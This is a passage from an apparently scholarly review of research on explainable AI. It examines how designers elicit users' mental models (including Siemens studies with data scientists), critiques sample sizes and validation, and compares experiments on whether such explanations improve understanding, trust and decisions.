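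Degen, Budnik and colleagues (2021), in *How to Explain It to Facility Managers?*, interviewed four facility managers about software that reports building incidents, such as an air conditioner that isn't working, along with likely causes. The researchers asked whether the managers would expect anything different if the reports came from machine learning, which can be wrong, instead of fixed rules. All four said they would, and they wanted several options for each incident, a confidence level for each option, and details in the language of building technology.

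Four interviews are limited evidence, but the last request recurs in the later studies. Meeting it at the circuit board factory would mean telling the operator that the lamps are dim, not that the input data have drifted. A 2022 study of energy engineers added that people in the same job need different explanations at different steps of their work. This supports drawing a separate diagram for each task, as the group later did.

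Degen, Budnik and colleagues (2023), in *How to Explain It to a Model Manager?*, studied model managers, who monitor several AI systems used for quality control in manufacturing. The researchers drew up a causal chain to represent the mental model they assumed these managers had. In their example, the first cause is in the factory, which changes its soldering paste. The second is in the AI system, whose F1 score falls from 61% to 37%. The chain ends with an action to correct the problem.

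The team also designed five screens showing a list of incidents, the symptom, suggested causes, suggested actions and, after someone had acted, whether the action had worked. Dotted lines connected the change of paste with the drop in the score. Ten participants walked through this mock-up and picked out the parts that helped them understand what had happened, trust the software and take action. They also chose among eight ways of presenting the system's confidence, from hiding it to showing a percentage with a checklist behind it.

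The questions about the chain itself came near the end. Participants rated the statement that the chain "reflects the key elements of an incident very well" and said what else they needed to see, mostly by choosing from a list of the chain's own parts. This is a weak check, because someone who has just gone through screens about a symptom, its causes and a remedy will probably agree that an incident consists of those things. The researchers concluded that a mental model for explanations is an effective way to identify what people in a role need, but participants had no other kind of model to compare it with.

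In 2024, twelve people took part in a study of testers who check AI-based systems. This time the researchers asked directly what was missing from the draft mental model, what was unnecessary and what belonged elsewhere. In the same interview, they asked which parts of the model would help a tester understand, check, predict and trust the results. Afterwards they warned against evaluating a mental model and identifying explanation content in the same study.

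It is easy to see why. Suppose a tester remarks that the diagram doesn't show who last changed a test, and ten minutes later has to choose the content that would make her trust the result. She can't choose what she wants most because it isn't on the diagram. (The example is invented.)

Degen and colleagues later said they had not validated a draft mental model. This slightly understates their work, because users evaluated one in 2023 and 2024. But the researchers never corrected the draft before asking users to choose from it.

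### Six steps, two tasks and four questions

The 2025 study separated the two activities. Its research team consisted of a human-centred AI researcher and two data scientists, and the procedure had six steps:

1. The human-centred AI researcher and one of the data scientists drafted a "raw" mental model for explanations.
2. All three team members checked and improved it, which produced the "initial" model.
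3. Twelve data scientists from outside the team said what was missing, unnecessary or in the wrong place.
4. The team revised the model.
5. The team made screen mock-ups based on the revised model.
6. Data scientists went through the revised model and the mock-ups, and chose the content that would serve each of five purposes.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 were new. The researchers imagined a largely automated system in which a data scientist would still have three tasks. She would first define the objectives, which the team decided needed no explanation because she enters them herself. The team made a diagram for each of the other two tasks.

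In the first of these, **generating a model**, the system tries combinations of a data set, a model and the model's parameters. It ranks them, and the data scientist selects one. In the second, **maintaining a model**, the system detects a symptom such as a falling F1 score, ranks the possible causes, and then ranks the "responsive actions" that might help.

For both tasks, the team answered the same four questions about what a data scientist needs to see. They asked what would help her understand how the system arrived at its outcome, understand why it did, judge whether the outcome is valid, and predict how effective it will be in future use.

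Some of the answers were useful. For maintenance, the "how" question produced a sequence from the highest-ranked symptom to its highest-ranked cause, then to the highest-ranked action. Other answers were nearly circular. To judge whether a combination is the right one, the data scientist would look at its "combined criteria value", the number the system used to rank it, which won't help her much if she doubts the ranking.

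Degen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that standard questions "ensure complete coverage of explanation needs". Their own interviews are good evidence against this, because the team had used the questions to prepare its drafts and participants then found dozens of gaps in those drafts. The questions also don't mention comparing one outcome with another, yet in the second round participants selected more content in the maintenance diagram for comparison than for any other purpose.

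### How "objectives" became "inputs"

The first round ran from August to December 2024. The human-centred AI researcher interviewed each of the twelve participants by video for one to two hours, and the two data scientists on the team joined to answer technical questions. Their presence probably prevented misunderstandings, though it may have made some participants politer about the diagram. Afterwards, the three team members recorded the answers independently and decided in a workshop what to change.

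The draft for generating a model began with a box called "objectives", which contained measures such as accuracy, F1 score, data volume and training time, with their priorities. Ten of the twelve participants wanted something different. The researchers don't say which comments led to which changes, so the last column of the table is an inference from their two lists.

| Request | Participants | Likely result in the revised box |
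|---|---|---|
| Include the type of problem the AI should solve | 1 | A new part called "task" |
| Include the conditions the system is designed to work in | 1 | A new part called "environment and context" |
| Separate constraints from objectives | 5 | Two parts, "constraints" and "objectives" |
| Allow hardware, software and types of model as constraints | 3 | More detail under "constraints" |
| Allow users to enter data sets | 1 | Data sets listed under "constraints" |
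| Include benchmarks for judging new models | 1 | Benchmarks listed under "objectives" |
| Separate development from operation | 2 | Both phases under "constraints" and "objectives" |
| Separate the application, the computer system and the AI | 1 | All three under "constraints" and "objectives" |

The new box is called "inputs". For the circuit board factory, the draft might have held a minimum F1 score and a limit on training time. The revised box would also record the task (visual inspection of boards), the station's lighting and belt speed, and the need to run the model on the industrial computer beside the belt. The team reused this box in the maintenance diagram at one participant's request. Someone investigating the Monday drop could then see what lighting the model was meant for, which the draft had no obvious place to record.

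The revised box covers more of the job, but several of these requests are for ways to give the system information. Entering a data set is a function of the software, and the team had already decided that entering objectives required no explanation. Inputs can become part of an explanation, for instance if the system reports that it rejected the most accurate model because it would not fit on the industrial computer. The diagram doesn't distinguish inputs used in this way from inputs that a data scientist just enters in a form.

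Other parts of the maintenance diagram changed too. The participant who described the Monday pattern suggested grouping repeated symptoms, and the revised diagram has a place for these groups. Another asked for the cost of a repair and the cost of doing nothing. A third wanted the information arranged as a chain from context to symptom, cause and action, and this chain got its own box. The soldering paste study had started from nearly the same chain two years earlier.

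The researchers don't say how many people had to ask for something before they added it, or which requests they turned down. One participant wanted information on data governance, but the description of the revised diagram doesn't mention it. Another participant made 13 of the requests, so the result might have looked quite different without that person.

The interviewer asked everyone which content was unnecessary, but the published feedback includes no requests to remove anything. This looks like the "why-not mentality" again. The diagram for generating a model grew from four main boxes to five, and the one for maintenance grew from four to seven.

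### What participants chose in the second round

In January 2025, the same twelve people returned for interviews of 60 to 90 minutes. They saw the revised diagrams together with the mock-ups and selected every box they thought would help with each of five purposes, which Degen and colleagues call explanation intents: understanding the reason for an outcome, comparing outcomes, checking accuracy, predicting effectiveness and trusting an outcome.

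Each cell in the following tables could have reached 12. These are the selections for generating a model:

| Box | Reason | Comparison | Accuracy | Prediction | Trust | Total (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 Inputs | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| E2 Combination details, historical | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 22 |
| E3 Combination details, simulated | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 17 |
| E4 Combination description, interim and final | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 31 |
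| E5 Ranked combinations | 11 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 36 |
| **Total (of 60)** | 31 | 24 | 22 | 20 | 29 | **126 (of 300)** |

And these are the selections for maintaining one:

| Box | Reason | Comparison | Accuracy | Prediction | Trust | Total (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 Inputs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| E6 Reported symptom | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| E7 Ranked causes, historical | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 19 |
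| E8 Evidence for each action, historical | 8 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 32 |
| E9 Evidence for each action, simulated | 7 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| E10 Ranked actions | 7 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 41 |
| E11 Causal chain | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total (of 84)** | 30 | 39 | 22 | 28 | 34 | **153 (of 420)** |

Participants therefore made 42% of the possible selections for the first task and 36% for the second. They were selective, but somebody chose every box, and only one of the 60 combinations of box and purpose got no votes at all. The researchers hadn't set a minimum in advance, so the figures give little ground for dropping any box. (In their text they name E7, with 19 selections, as the third most popular box for maintenance. Their table has E9 well ahead of it with 30, and the table's rows and columns add up correctly.)

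For both tasks, participants most often chose the ranked list at the end of the diagram, which makes sense for people who have to pick something from it. But explanations are supposed to add to the outcome, and Degen and colleagues give "ranked responsive actions" as the system's output for maintenance. The E10 box also contains confidence levels, repair times and an account of how the ranking works, which do explain something. Because participants chose whole boxes, we can't tell whether they wanted these details or mainly the list.

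The inputs box did poorly, even though many people had asked the team to extend it. It got a third of the possible votes for the first task and 7 out of 60 for the second. Perhaps participants saw it as something they needed to fill in and didn't expect to learn much about the result from it.

The causal chain also got 7 votes out of 60, and only one person chose it for understanding the reason for an outcome. The researchers still conclude that explanation content should form a "causal story", which they call consistent with their earlier studies. A chain might be a good way to arrange other content even if it isn't very informative by itself, but the second round offers little support for the researchers' conclusion. The researchers also caution that such a chain is only an assertion, and that data scientists need to check whether each link is really causal.

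Participants then ranked the five purposes, after leaving out any they considered worthless. Understanding the reason came first, with a mean rank of 2.2, followed by prediction at 2.8, comparison and trust at 2.9 each, and accuracy at 3.2. These means overstate how highly participants valued some purposes, because they don't count exclusions. Three participants excluded accuracy, two excluded trust and one excluded prediction. If each exclusion counts as last place, the mean rank worsens to 3.7 for accuracy and 3.3 for trust, and comparison moves slightly ahead of prediction. One participant who excluded trust called the work "an objective task", but across the whole group, trust was the second most selected purpose for both tasks.

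For each of the two diagrams, seven of the twelve agreed that the content helps a data scientist make a confident decision, four strongly agreed, and one was neutral.

### Whether revision made the models better

Degen and colleagues write that refining a mental model for explanations "increases significantly its quality". They concluded this by comparing the content of the initial and revised versions. The comparison shows that the team changed the diagram a great deal, but not that the changes improved it, because nobody measured quality separately. "Significantly" doesn't refer to a statistical test here. Most data scientists would probably still prefer the revised version.

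According to the interview guide, first-round participants also rated, on a five-point scale, whether the draft content would help a data scientist decide confidently. Those ratings could have served as a partial baseline, but the paper doesn't report them. Without them, readers can't tell how much of an improvement, if any, the second-round average of 4.25 out of 5 represents.

Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret. The second time, participants also saw mock-ups, which may have made the content easier to imagine. By then they knew the subject better, after spending up to two hours with the drafts, and they could recognise their own suggestions in the new version. A control group shown the unrevised diagrams with equally polished mock-ups would have helped to separate these effects.

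The statement they rated is also about confidence, which a data scientist could feel after reading a detailed but completely wrong account of why the F1 score dropped. Some participants evidently had this in mind. One wasn't sure that the ranked results and metrics would "test the right things", and another pointed out that the system might not cover every cause. A third said that staff would have to check the cause in person while the models were still new, since machines can make mistakes.

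Several people also pointed out gaps that the revision had left or created. One said the absolute values of inputs and objectives were missing, and another wanted a simulation over a set period to show the effect of an action. A third found causal connections missing from both diagrams and thought the maintenance information wasn't very user-friendly. These comments are as specific as many from the first round, but the researchers report no second revision.

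### What a sample of twelve can justify

For both rounds, the researchers aimed for twelve participants to reach saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new issues. They cite two works in support. *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (Guest, Bunce and Johnson, 2006) analysed 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria about how accurately people report their sexual behaviour. The 30 interviews from Ghana produced 109 codes, or labels for distinct ideas, of which 80 had appeared after six interviews and 100 after twelve.

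Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed later tests of the same kind. Studies reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, averaging 12 or 13, once a few extreme cases were excluded. Twelve is therefore a sensible number to plan for when participants are similar and the topic is narrow.

Planning for saturation doesn't guarantee reaching it, though. On the pages the Siemens researchers cite, Guest and colleagues write that it is hard to say how generalisable their findings are, and Hennink and Kaiser warn against using their range as a generic sample size. Hennink and Kaiser also criticise researchers who support a claim of saturation with citations but no evidence from their own data. Vasileiou, Barnett and colleagues (2018), in *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, likewise recommend using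 features of the study itself to judge whether a sample is adequate.

A rough version of that check is possible here because the 2025 paper lists which participants made each request. By one count, the first round produced 37 separate requests, and 26 of them were each made by only one participant, so a thirteenth interview would probably have added new ones.

A standard statistical shortcut, the Good–Turing estimate, puts a number on this. It takes the share of all mentions that are one-offs as the chance that the next mention will be new:

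26 ÷ 54 ≈ 48%

The total of 54 includes repeats, so five people asking for the same thing count as five. The estimate assumes that mentions are independent, which they aren't when one person makes 13 of them. Somebody else might also divide up the requests differently. But the first round's results would have to be very different before we could call it saturated.

Saturation can also mean understanding the issues as well as listing them all. Vasileiou and colleagues describe a study in which nine interviews were enough to identify the issues, but understanding their different aspects took 16 to 24. Twelve data scientists might be enough to show that people want "evidence" for a suggested action, but not to work out what each would accept as evidence.

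These twelve participants may not have been very similar. Their industrial experience ranged from 3 to 36 years, and only seven had maintained a model. The other five met the screening rules but were judging a diagram about a job they hadn't done. The team recruited everyone from within Siemens through personal networks, which makes the group more alike in some ways but less typical of data scientists elsewhere.

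A smaller mismatch is that most of the research behind the number twelve is about health. Another is that the Siemens team held its interviews online, while most of that research used in-person interviews, according to Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024) in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*.

The argument from saturation is weakest for the second round, which the researchers call quantitative. Saturation concerns whether a set of interviews has covered the range of ideas, not how precisely a count describes a wider group. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a methodology guide, also separates saturation from estimating population figures. If the twelve had been a random sample, 11 out of 12 agreeing would give a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to nearly 100% for data scientists in general. They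 weren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. The difference between 32 votes for E8 and 30 for E9 doesn't indicate which one data scientists in general need more.

The researchers could have better defended the small first round by citing "information power", which the same guide describes. A study needs fewer participants, on this view, if its aim is narrow, its participants have specific relevant knowledge and the interviews are rich. Long conversations with experienced data scientists about two diagrams meet all three conditions quite well. That would justify taking the participants' suggestions seriously, without claiming that the list was complete.

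Degen and colleagues list the reuse of participants as a limitation. They attribute it to research constraints and cost, and say it probably biased participants' views in the second round. It weakens the check more than the vote, because people who helped write a diagram can't judge it independently. Having the same twelve people in both rounds could also have been useful, because the team could have compared each person's ratings of the draft and the revision.

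### The study by its own three criteria

The study meets C1, which requires explanation content, though less neatly than its diagrams suggest. The diagrams' boxes contain evidence, causes, confidence levels and simulated results that a data scientist could use to question a recommendation. But they also contain settings she would enter herself and the ranked outcomes she is supposed to question.

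Under C2, researchers should elicit, validate and improve mental models with representatives of the target group. The improvement is the best documented part. The researchers print the old content, the comments and the new content, so readers can largely trace what changed. The elicitation is less convincing, because the research team produced the first drafts and counted its own two data scientists as representatives of the users. The twelve participants had to react to boxes someone else had drawn, and nobody asked them to describe a recent failure or to draw their own diagram first. Oliveira and colleagues, by contrast, built their record from what their specialists said while examining images.

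The researchers validated the mental models twice, both times by asking people for their opinions. In the first round, people who had not drafted the models said what was missing, which is a fair test of whether colleagues accept the content. In the second, the same people commented on a version they had influenced. By a strict standard, no independent group of users has validated the revised models.

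The study satisfies C3 most clearly. The system did not exist yet, and the team made its mock-ups only after revising the diagrams, so the team could still add anything the participants asked for. But nobody checked whether a system could supply what they requested. The maintenance diagram includes the projected return on a repair, the expected downtime and the cost of doing nothing, and a factory might not have the data to estimate any of these.

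The researchers also acknowledge that they relied on interviews, and that a usability test would show whether the content is effective, efficient and satisfactory. A simple test wouldn't have required a working system. The team could have filled in the mock-ups for an invented Monday drop, included one misleading cause among the suggestions, and checked whether data scientists spotted it.

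## Experiments on explanations built from users' mental models

Degen and colleagues stopped at diagrams and mock-ups, so they couldn't find out whether explanations built from them would help anyone maintain a model. Other researchers have run experiments that come closer. Their results bear on three different claims, which are easy to run together:

- People with better mental models of a system perform better.
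- Explanations give people better mental models.
- Explanations are better when designers elicit users' mental models first.

At the factory, a data scientist might learn from an explanation that the classifier mistakes shadows for scratches, which might help her fix the Monday drop sooner. But the designer of that explanation could have learned everything in it from the engineer who trained the classifier, without asking any data scientist how she thinks. Only the claim about designers concerns elicitation, and it has the least evidence.

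### Knowing how a system works

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught 40 people ten procedures for operating a small control panel with switches, buttons and lights, usually to make one of the lights flash. Half the participants learned the steps by rote. The other half first learned how the panel supposedly worked inside, as a "phaser bank" from *Star Trek* that drew its power through a booster and two accumulators. They had to pass a quiz on this before receiving the same training in the procedures as the first group.

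| | Rote group | Group that learned the device model |
|---|---|---|
| Average training time per procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Correct responses over three tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct responses after about a week | 71% | 78% |
| Use of a shortcut after about a week, when there was one | 16% | 48% |

Learning the model took 1,141 seconds on average, more than the roughly 760 seconds it saved in training. People who knew the model were also more likely to leave the firing button unpressed because they wrongly concluded that the panel couldn't work. Based on the published percentages, this happened about 49 times in their group and 15 times in the rote group, even though the rote group made far more errors overall.

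In another experiment, people had to work out the procedures themselves. Those who knew the device model inferred the right steps in almost the minimum possible time, while the others relied on trial and error. Kieras, in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, concluded that a device model helps because people can infer the exact steps from it, and that the general principles behind a system aren't important. The phaser bank was fictional, but that didn't matter because the connections between its parts matched the panel's behaviour.

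Kieras and Bovair taught the model directly, whereas Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, looked at whether people could build one from a system's explanations. They gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with paper explanations of why the system had picked the songs. The explanations varied in soundness (how truthful each part was) and completeness (how much of the system they covered). In the least sound version, a single feature such as loudness stood in for the system's 100 decision trees.

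The researchers scored each person's mental model from 0 to 10 by counting correct and incorrect statements about the system. Three of the top four scores came from the four people given the soundest and most complete explanations. Those given sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst scores. Everyone at some point assumed that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although one of the sheets listed everything it did use. These results are suggestive at best, because each version had only four or five people and there was no group without explanations.

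An experiment presented in April 2026 tested both whether an explanation affects users' mental models and whether those models affect performance. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI assistant that suggested next sentences. All of them knew little about such tools. Half watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked, including how a language model continues the user's text and how the system filters its suggestions before showing them. The researchers had set up the assistant so that two of every five suggestions contained a grammar or spelling mistake.

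The longer video improved people's understanding, according to a short quiz. But the people who watched it wrote letters with more mistakes, measured by how many corrections per word the proofreading program Grammarly suggested (d = 0.67, meaning the group averages were about two-thirds of a standard deviation apart). They also accepted more of the assistant's flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters (r = 0.35). They rated the assistant as easier to use (d = 0.60), though this difference wasn't significant after a correction for testing several ratings. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or in how relevant, clear and well-judged in tone their letters were.

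One experiment with 48 people can't settle much. The researchers had predicted the opposite result, and in a pilot with eight people the difference had gone the other way. Native English speakers made up 67% of the short-video group but only 42% of the long-video group. The researchers found no significant effect of this imbalance on the acceptance of flawed suggestions, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

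Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who felt they understood the assistant may have trusted it too much. Kieras's conclusion points to another possible explanation. Knowing how the phaser bank works lets someone work out which button to press, but knowing that a language model continues the writer's last sentence doesn't help her work out which suggestion has a spelling mistake. Hearing that the system filters its suggestions might even have made people think the suggestions had already been checked.

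If that is right, designers need to know what a user has to do as well as what she believes. This fits the idea of an explanation need, which is always specific to a task. It doesn't show whether designers have to elicit those needs from users or could work them out themselves.

### From ten interviews to a prompt

Nobody asked users what they thought before inventing the phaser bank or making the videos. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, did begin with users. They propose a process called MIND-X and try it out on a system that detects fake product reviews. It has six steps:

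1. Start with a trained classifier.
2. Elicit how users think about the task.
3. Generate explanations that connect the classifier's results with the users' concepts.
4. Decide what the explanations should achieve.
5. Adapt the explanations to those goals and to the audience.
6. Test them with people.

The process starts from a trained classifier, so elicitation comes after the AI model is trained but before the explanations are designed. The process therefore meets C3 only in the way the fitness app project did.

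For the elicitation step, the researchers interviewed ten people by video and had them judge genuine and fake reviews while thinking aloud. All ten had a university degree, and seven came from computing or human-computer interaction, so they weren't typical shoppers. The researchers summarised what they looked for:

| Cue | What participants made of it |
|---|---|
| Short review in plain words | Probably genuine |
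| Long, elaborate description | Suspicious |
| Good and bad points together | Probably genuine |
| Emotion | Genuine if it seems natural, suspicious if everything is wonderful |
| Repeated urging to buy | Suspicious |
| Photos | Genuine if casual, suspicious if they look professional |
| Contradictions or irrelevant stories | Suspicious |

Participants knew that these cues could mislead them. One had believed that fake reviews were long and polished, but changed their mind after seeing how the system had classified some of them.

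The cues are a mental model of the task because they describe how people judge reviews, not how people think a classifier judges them. Like the team that recorded how doctors explain their diagnoses, Naveed and colleagues assumed that an AI system should give its reasons in the same terms people use. They don't report a round in which users corrected the list, so the study meets only the eliciting part of C2.

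The researchers then turned the cues into instructions for ChatGPT 5.0. In one prompt, they asked it to classify a review as real or fake and to justify the verdict with at least two or three chains of the form "cue → perception → explanation". For example, a chain might start with polished language, which feels promotional, and conclude that the review reads like marketing copy. In another prompt, they provided this output without the review itself and asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language" for a shopper who needs to understand the verdict quickly.

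The resulting explanations follow the cues only loosely. The people interviewed tended to distrust long, detailed reviews, but the explanation for a long review of a laptop case cites its "concrete, sensory details" in its favour. It also cites a spelling mistake as a sign of a real buyer, while the explanation for a toy review cites awkward grammar as a sign of a fake. The summary of cues mentions neither spelling nor grammar, so some of the content probably came from the language model rather than the interviews.

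### Prose against highlighted words

To test the explanations, Naveed and colleagues recruited 192 online shoppers through Prolific and kept the 166 who passed every attention check. Each participant looked at three fake and three genuine reviews, with two explanations for each review. One explanation was the prose from ChatGPT, set out as a short list of reasons. The other was the review itself, with its most influential words shaded green or red. The shading came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a neural network's prediction back to the words that contributed to it.

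Participants compared the two explanations on six measures, using a scale from −2 (the highlighting was much better) to +2 (the prose was much better), with 0 meaning no difference. The statistic d is the average rating divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, and it measures how far people were from having no preference.

| Measure | Average | d |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
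| Understandability | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Decision support | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Mental effort (positive means the prose took less) | 0.83 | 0.66 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a d above 0.8 is large. The researchers' significance tests treat all 996 ratings (166 people times six reviews) as independent, which they aren't, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. The participants still clearly preferred the prose. Even if each person had repeated one rating six times, leaving only 166 independent observations, the smallest effect would be highly significant (t = 0.66 × √166 ≈ 8.5).

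The six ratings may not reflect six separate preferences. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, and trust and decision support at about 0.96, so participants barely distinguished between them. Only mental effort was somewhat distinct. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and advise caution about the order of the results. The "decision support" rating records whether people felt that an explanation helped them decide. The study didn't measure whether they got better at spotting fakes, and it included no prediction test.

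The bigger difficulty is that the two explanations differed in several respects at once:

| | Prose | Highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A list of reasons in full sentences | Shaded words |
| Elicited cues | In the prompt | Not used |
| System being explained | ChatGPT 5.0 | A separate fake review classifier |
| Stated aim | To be convincing, trustworthy and simple | To show which words influenced the prediction |

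No condition used prose without the elicited cues, so we can't tell whether participants liked the cues or just liked having reasons in plain English. A language model with no information about users would probably also flag the contradiction in one review, whose writer claims to have used a pair of gloves for months and not to have used them yet. The highlighting was also at a disadvantage, since the shaded reviews printed in the paper have no capital letters or full stops.

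Some of the participants' comments suggest that the format mattered a great deal. One wanted a short note beside each highlighted word on why it was relevant. Several suggested combining brief prose with a few highlights, and some found the prose too long or repetitive.

Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that the two explanations they compared weren't equivalent. They wanted to find out which kind of explanation suits a task where real and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, and they answered that for these two explanations. They also argue, correctly, that fluent language alone doesn't guarantee a good explanation, but they would have needed to test prose without the cues to show that the interviews added anything. Without that comparison, the high ratings don't support their suggestion that ten interviews captured the essential patterns in people's reasoning.

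### Letting people choose what stands out

An older pair of experiments, in *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), better isolates the contribution of users because the format stayed the same. The paper starts from the observation that people explaining something usually select the causes they think will matter to the listener rather than listing every one.

In their experiments, people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI classifier. The basic explanation highlighted the ten words that had most influenced the classifier's prediction, in blue if they pointed towards a positive review and in red if towards a negative one. The selective version showed the same ten words but greyed out those the reader would probably consider irrelevant.

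The researchers first used ten sample reviews to find out which words each person considered relevant. One group wrote down the words they thought were important. Another group said whether they agreed with the words the classifier had highlighted. A small statistical model was then trained on these answers to predict which words the same person would find relevant in other reviews. The control group skipped this stage and saw all the highlighting in full colour. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews, half of which the classifier had got wrong.

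Greying out words can help people catch such errors. Suppose the classifier calls a hostile review positive, mainly because of the words "Friday" and "cinema". Once those two are grey, a red "dull" is easier to notice, and the reader has a reason to doubt the verdict. (The example is invented.)

That experiment had 118 participants. In a follow-up with 161, the greying was based on answers from a panel of similar people, so participants saw selective explanations without giving any input. Across both experiments, Lai and colleagues found evidence that selective explanations improved decisions and reduced over-reliance, meaning people followed the classifier less often when it was wrong. People also consistently felt they understood the classifier better. Those who had given their own input also found the AI more useful but reported a higher overall workload.

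The researchers attribute some of the benefits to the chance to give input, not only to the resulting explanations. In the first experiment, people who gave input had also practised on ten reviews, which the control group had not. The panel experiment avoids both problems. It is also closer to how design teams work, since they usually interview a few representative users and design for many others.

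This is the best evidence so far that explanations can improve when people's views shape them, partly because the researchers measured decisions as well as opinions. But they elicited something much simpler than the Siemens diagrams or the cues for fake reviews. They asked which words mattered in one easy task, after the classifier already existed. No one has yet tested whether interviews about a whole job would improve explanations in the same way.

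### Convincing without being true

An explanation that matches how people already think may win them over without telling them what the system did. Sevastjanova and El-Assady, in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, work through this danger in a thought experiment about language models. By rationalization they mean that people fill the gaps in an explanation with reasons of their own and come to believe something false about the system. What happens depends on the explanation and on how the user responds to it:

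| Explanation | User's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and complete | Already agrees, or changes her mind | A true understanding of the system |
| Faithful and complete | Won't change her mind | Rationalization |
| Unfaithful | Accepts it and changes her mind | Rationalization |
| Unfaithful | Is sceptical | No understanding, but no new false belief |

An explanation built from elicited models may also be unfaithful but agree with what the user already believes, so nothing makes her sceptical. The thought experiment doesn't treat this case separately. Suppose data scientists at the factory often mention lighting in interviews, and the software learns to write about dim lamps because they find this convincing. If the real cause of a drop is a new coating on the boards, the user will replace the lamps and the drop will come back the next Monday.

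MIND-X is open to this objection. Naveed and colleagues say their prompt isn't meant to reproduce the classifier's internal logic, and they didn't measure faithfulness. ChatGPT produced both the verdicts and the reasons, but the stated reasons may not have led to the verdicts.

One of the six explanations wrongly treats the product as a device, although participants were told that they were choosing an e-book from the Kindle Store. ChatGPT correctly called the garbled, repetitive review fake, but one of its main reasons was that the review didn't mention the device's screen or battery life, which no reader would expect in a review of a novel.

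The measures of trust and persuasiveness can't detect a problem like this. For trust, the researchers asked people which explanation did more to make them believe that the AI had made the right decision, and for persuasiveness, which did more to convince them and influence their opinion. A false but well-written reason would score highly on both. The prompt had asked for a convincing and trustworthy text, so the scores of 1.22 and 1.04 suggest that ChatGPT followed these instructions.

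ChatGPT had also classified all six reviews correctly, so anyone who believed it got the right answer. We don't know how many people would have believed an equally fluent explanation of a wrong classification. The confidence ratings in the Siemens study have a similar weakness.

People sometimes notice that an explanation is unsound. In the music study, the three lowest trust scores came from people whose explanations reduced the system's reasoning to one feature, and one of them couldn't understand why the system kept going back to loudness. Smooth prose that mentions all the expected cues is probably harder to doubt than such a crude explanation. Plain highlighting can also mislead people. Sevastjanova and El-Assady cite experiments in which even random highlighting increased people's trust in a system's predictions.

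Designers can reasonably require explanations to be both faithful to the system and suited to the user's mental model. Sevastjanova and El-Assady want both, and also want explanations to be complete. In their discussion, Naveed and colleagues similarly call for explanations that make sense of both the system's decision and the evidence in the review. They recommend testing the two separately, and warn that relying on user approval alone could allow "fluent but unfounded stories".

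An explanation can fit a data scientist's vocabulary, task and available time and still be faithful to the system, even when it includes something she didn't expect, such as that the classifier is reacting to a reflection on the conveyor belt. But if "fit" means agreeing with what she already believes, it conflicts with fidelity whenever the system works differently from how she thinks it does, which is when she most needs an explanation.

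The selective explanations partly achieve both. The highlighted words still come from the classifier's explanation, and people's input determines only which of them stand out, while the rest stay visible in grey. Lai and colleagues considered hiding the irrelevant words, which would look cleaner but would leave out part of how the classifier works. They also found that people tended to reject words that went against a review's overall sentiment, even though the classifier had used them, so hiding every rejected word would have removed some of the evidence against the prediction.

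Fidelity and fit together may not be enough. The longer video about the writing assistant described the system accurately, and people understood it well enough to do better on a quiz, but they still let more mistakes through. A reminder to check each suggestion for spelling might have helped.

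## Studies of explanation needs in systems already in use

Early elicitation assumes that the needs people name beforehand are the ones they will have at work. Researchers studying systems in use found needs that users could hardly have stated in advance, but also beliefs that barely changed with experience.

### Clinicians who couldn't say what they needed

Sporsem and colleagues followed the Norwegian hospital project on cerebral palsy for 18 months, from the finished prediction model to a working application. Three clinicians tried it on nine infants, using a three-minute video of each. One researcher spent 73 hours in the clinic, dressed in scrubs to blend in. The team also interviewed the developers and sat in on their meetings.

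The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need in order to trust the system. The clinicians couldn't give a useful answer, even when shown mock-ups. They weren't familiar with AI, and they were thinking about real patients. So the developers gave the clinicians predictions without explanations and waited to see what they would ask.

The system predicted a 1% risk for the first infant, and the clinicians agreed and asked no questions. It also predicted 1% for the second infant, but the clinicians were slightly worried and had decided to see the child again in three months. One of them asked whether she could see what in the video the prediction was based on, to find out if they and the model were "thinking alike".

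The developers then watched the clinicians at work for three days. When the clinicians disagreed about one infant, the one who saw warning signs kept replaying a ten-second stretch of video, saying very little, until her two colleagues saw them too. By the third infant, the developers had made a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second stretch of the video. The clinicians went straight to the part with the higher risk, watched it again and noticed a clenched fist. They said this is usually a coincidence if there are no other signs. They used the graph in much the same way for most of the later infants.

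The clinicians had made hardly any early statements that could later be proved right or wrong. Because the developers wanted a technical account of the model's inner workings, they wrongly assumed that the clinicians would want one too.

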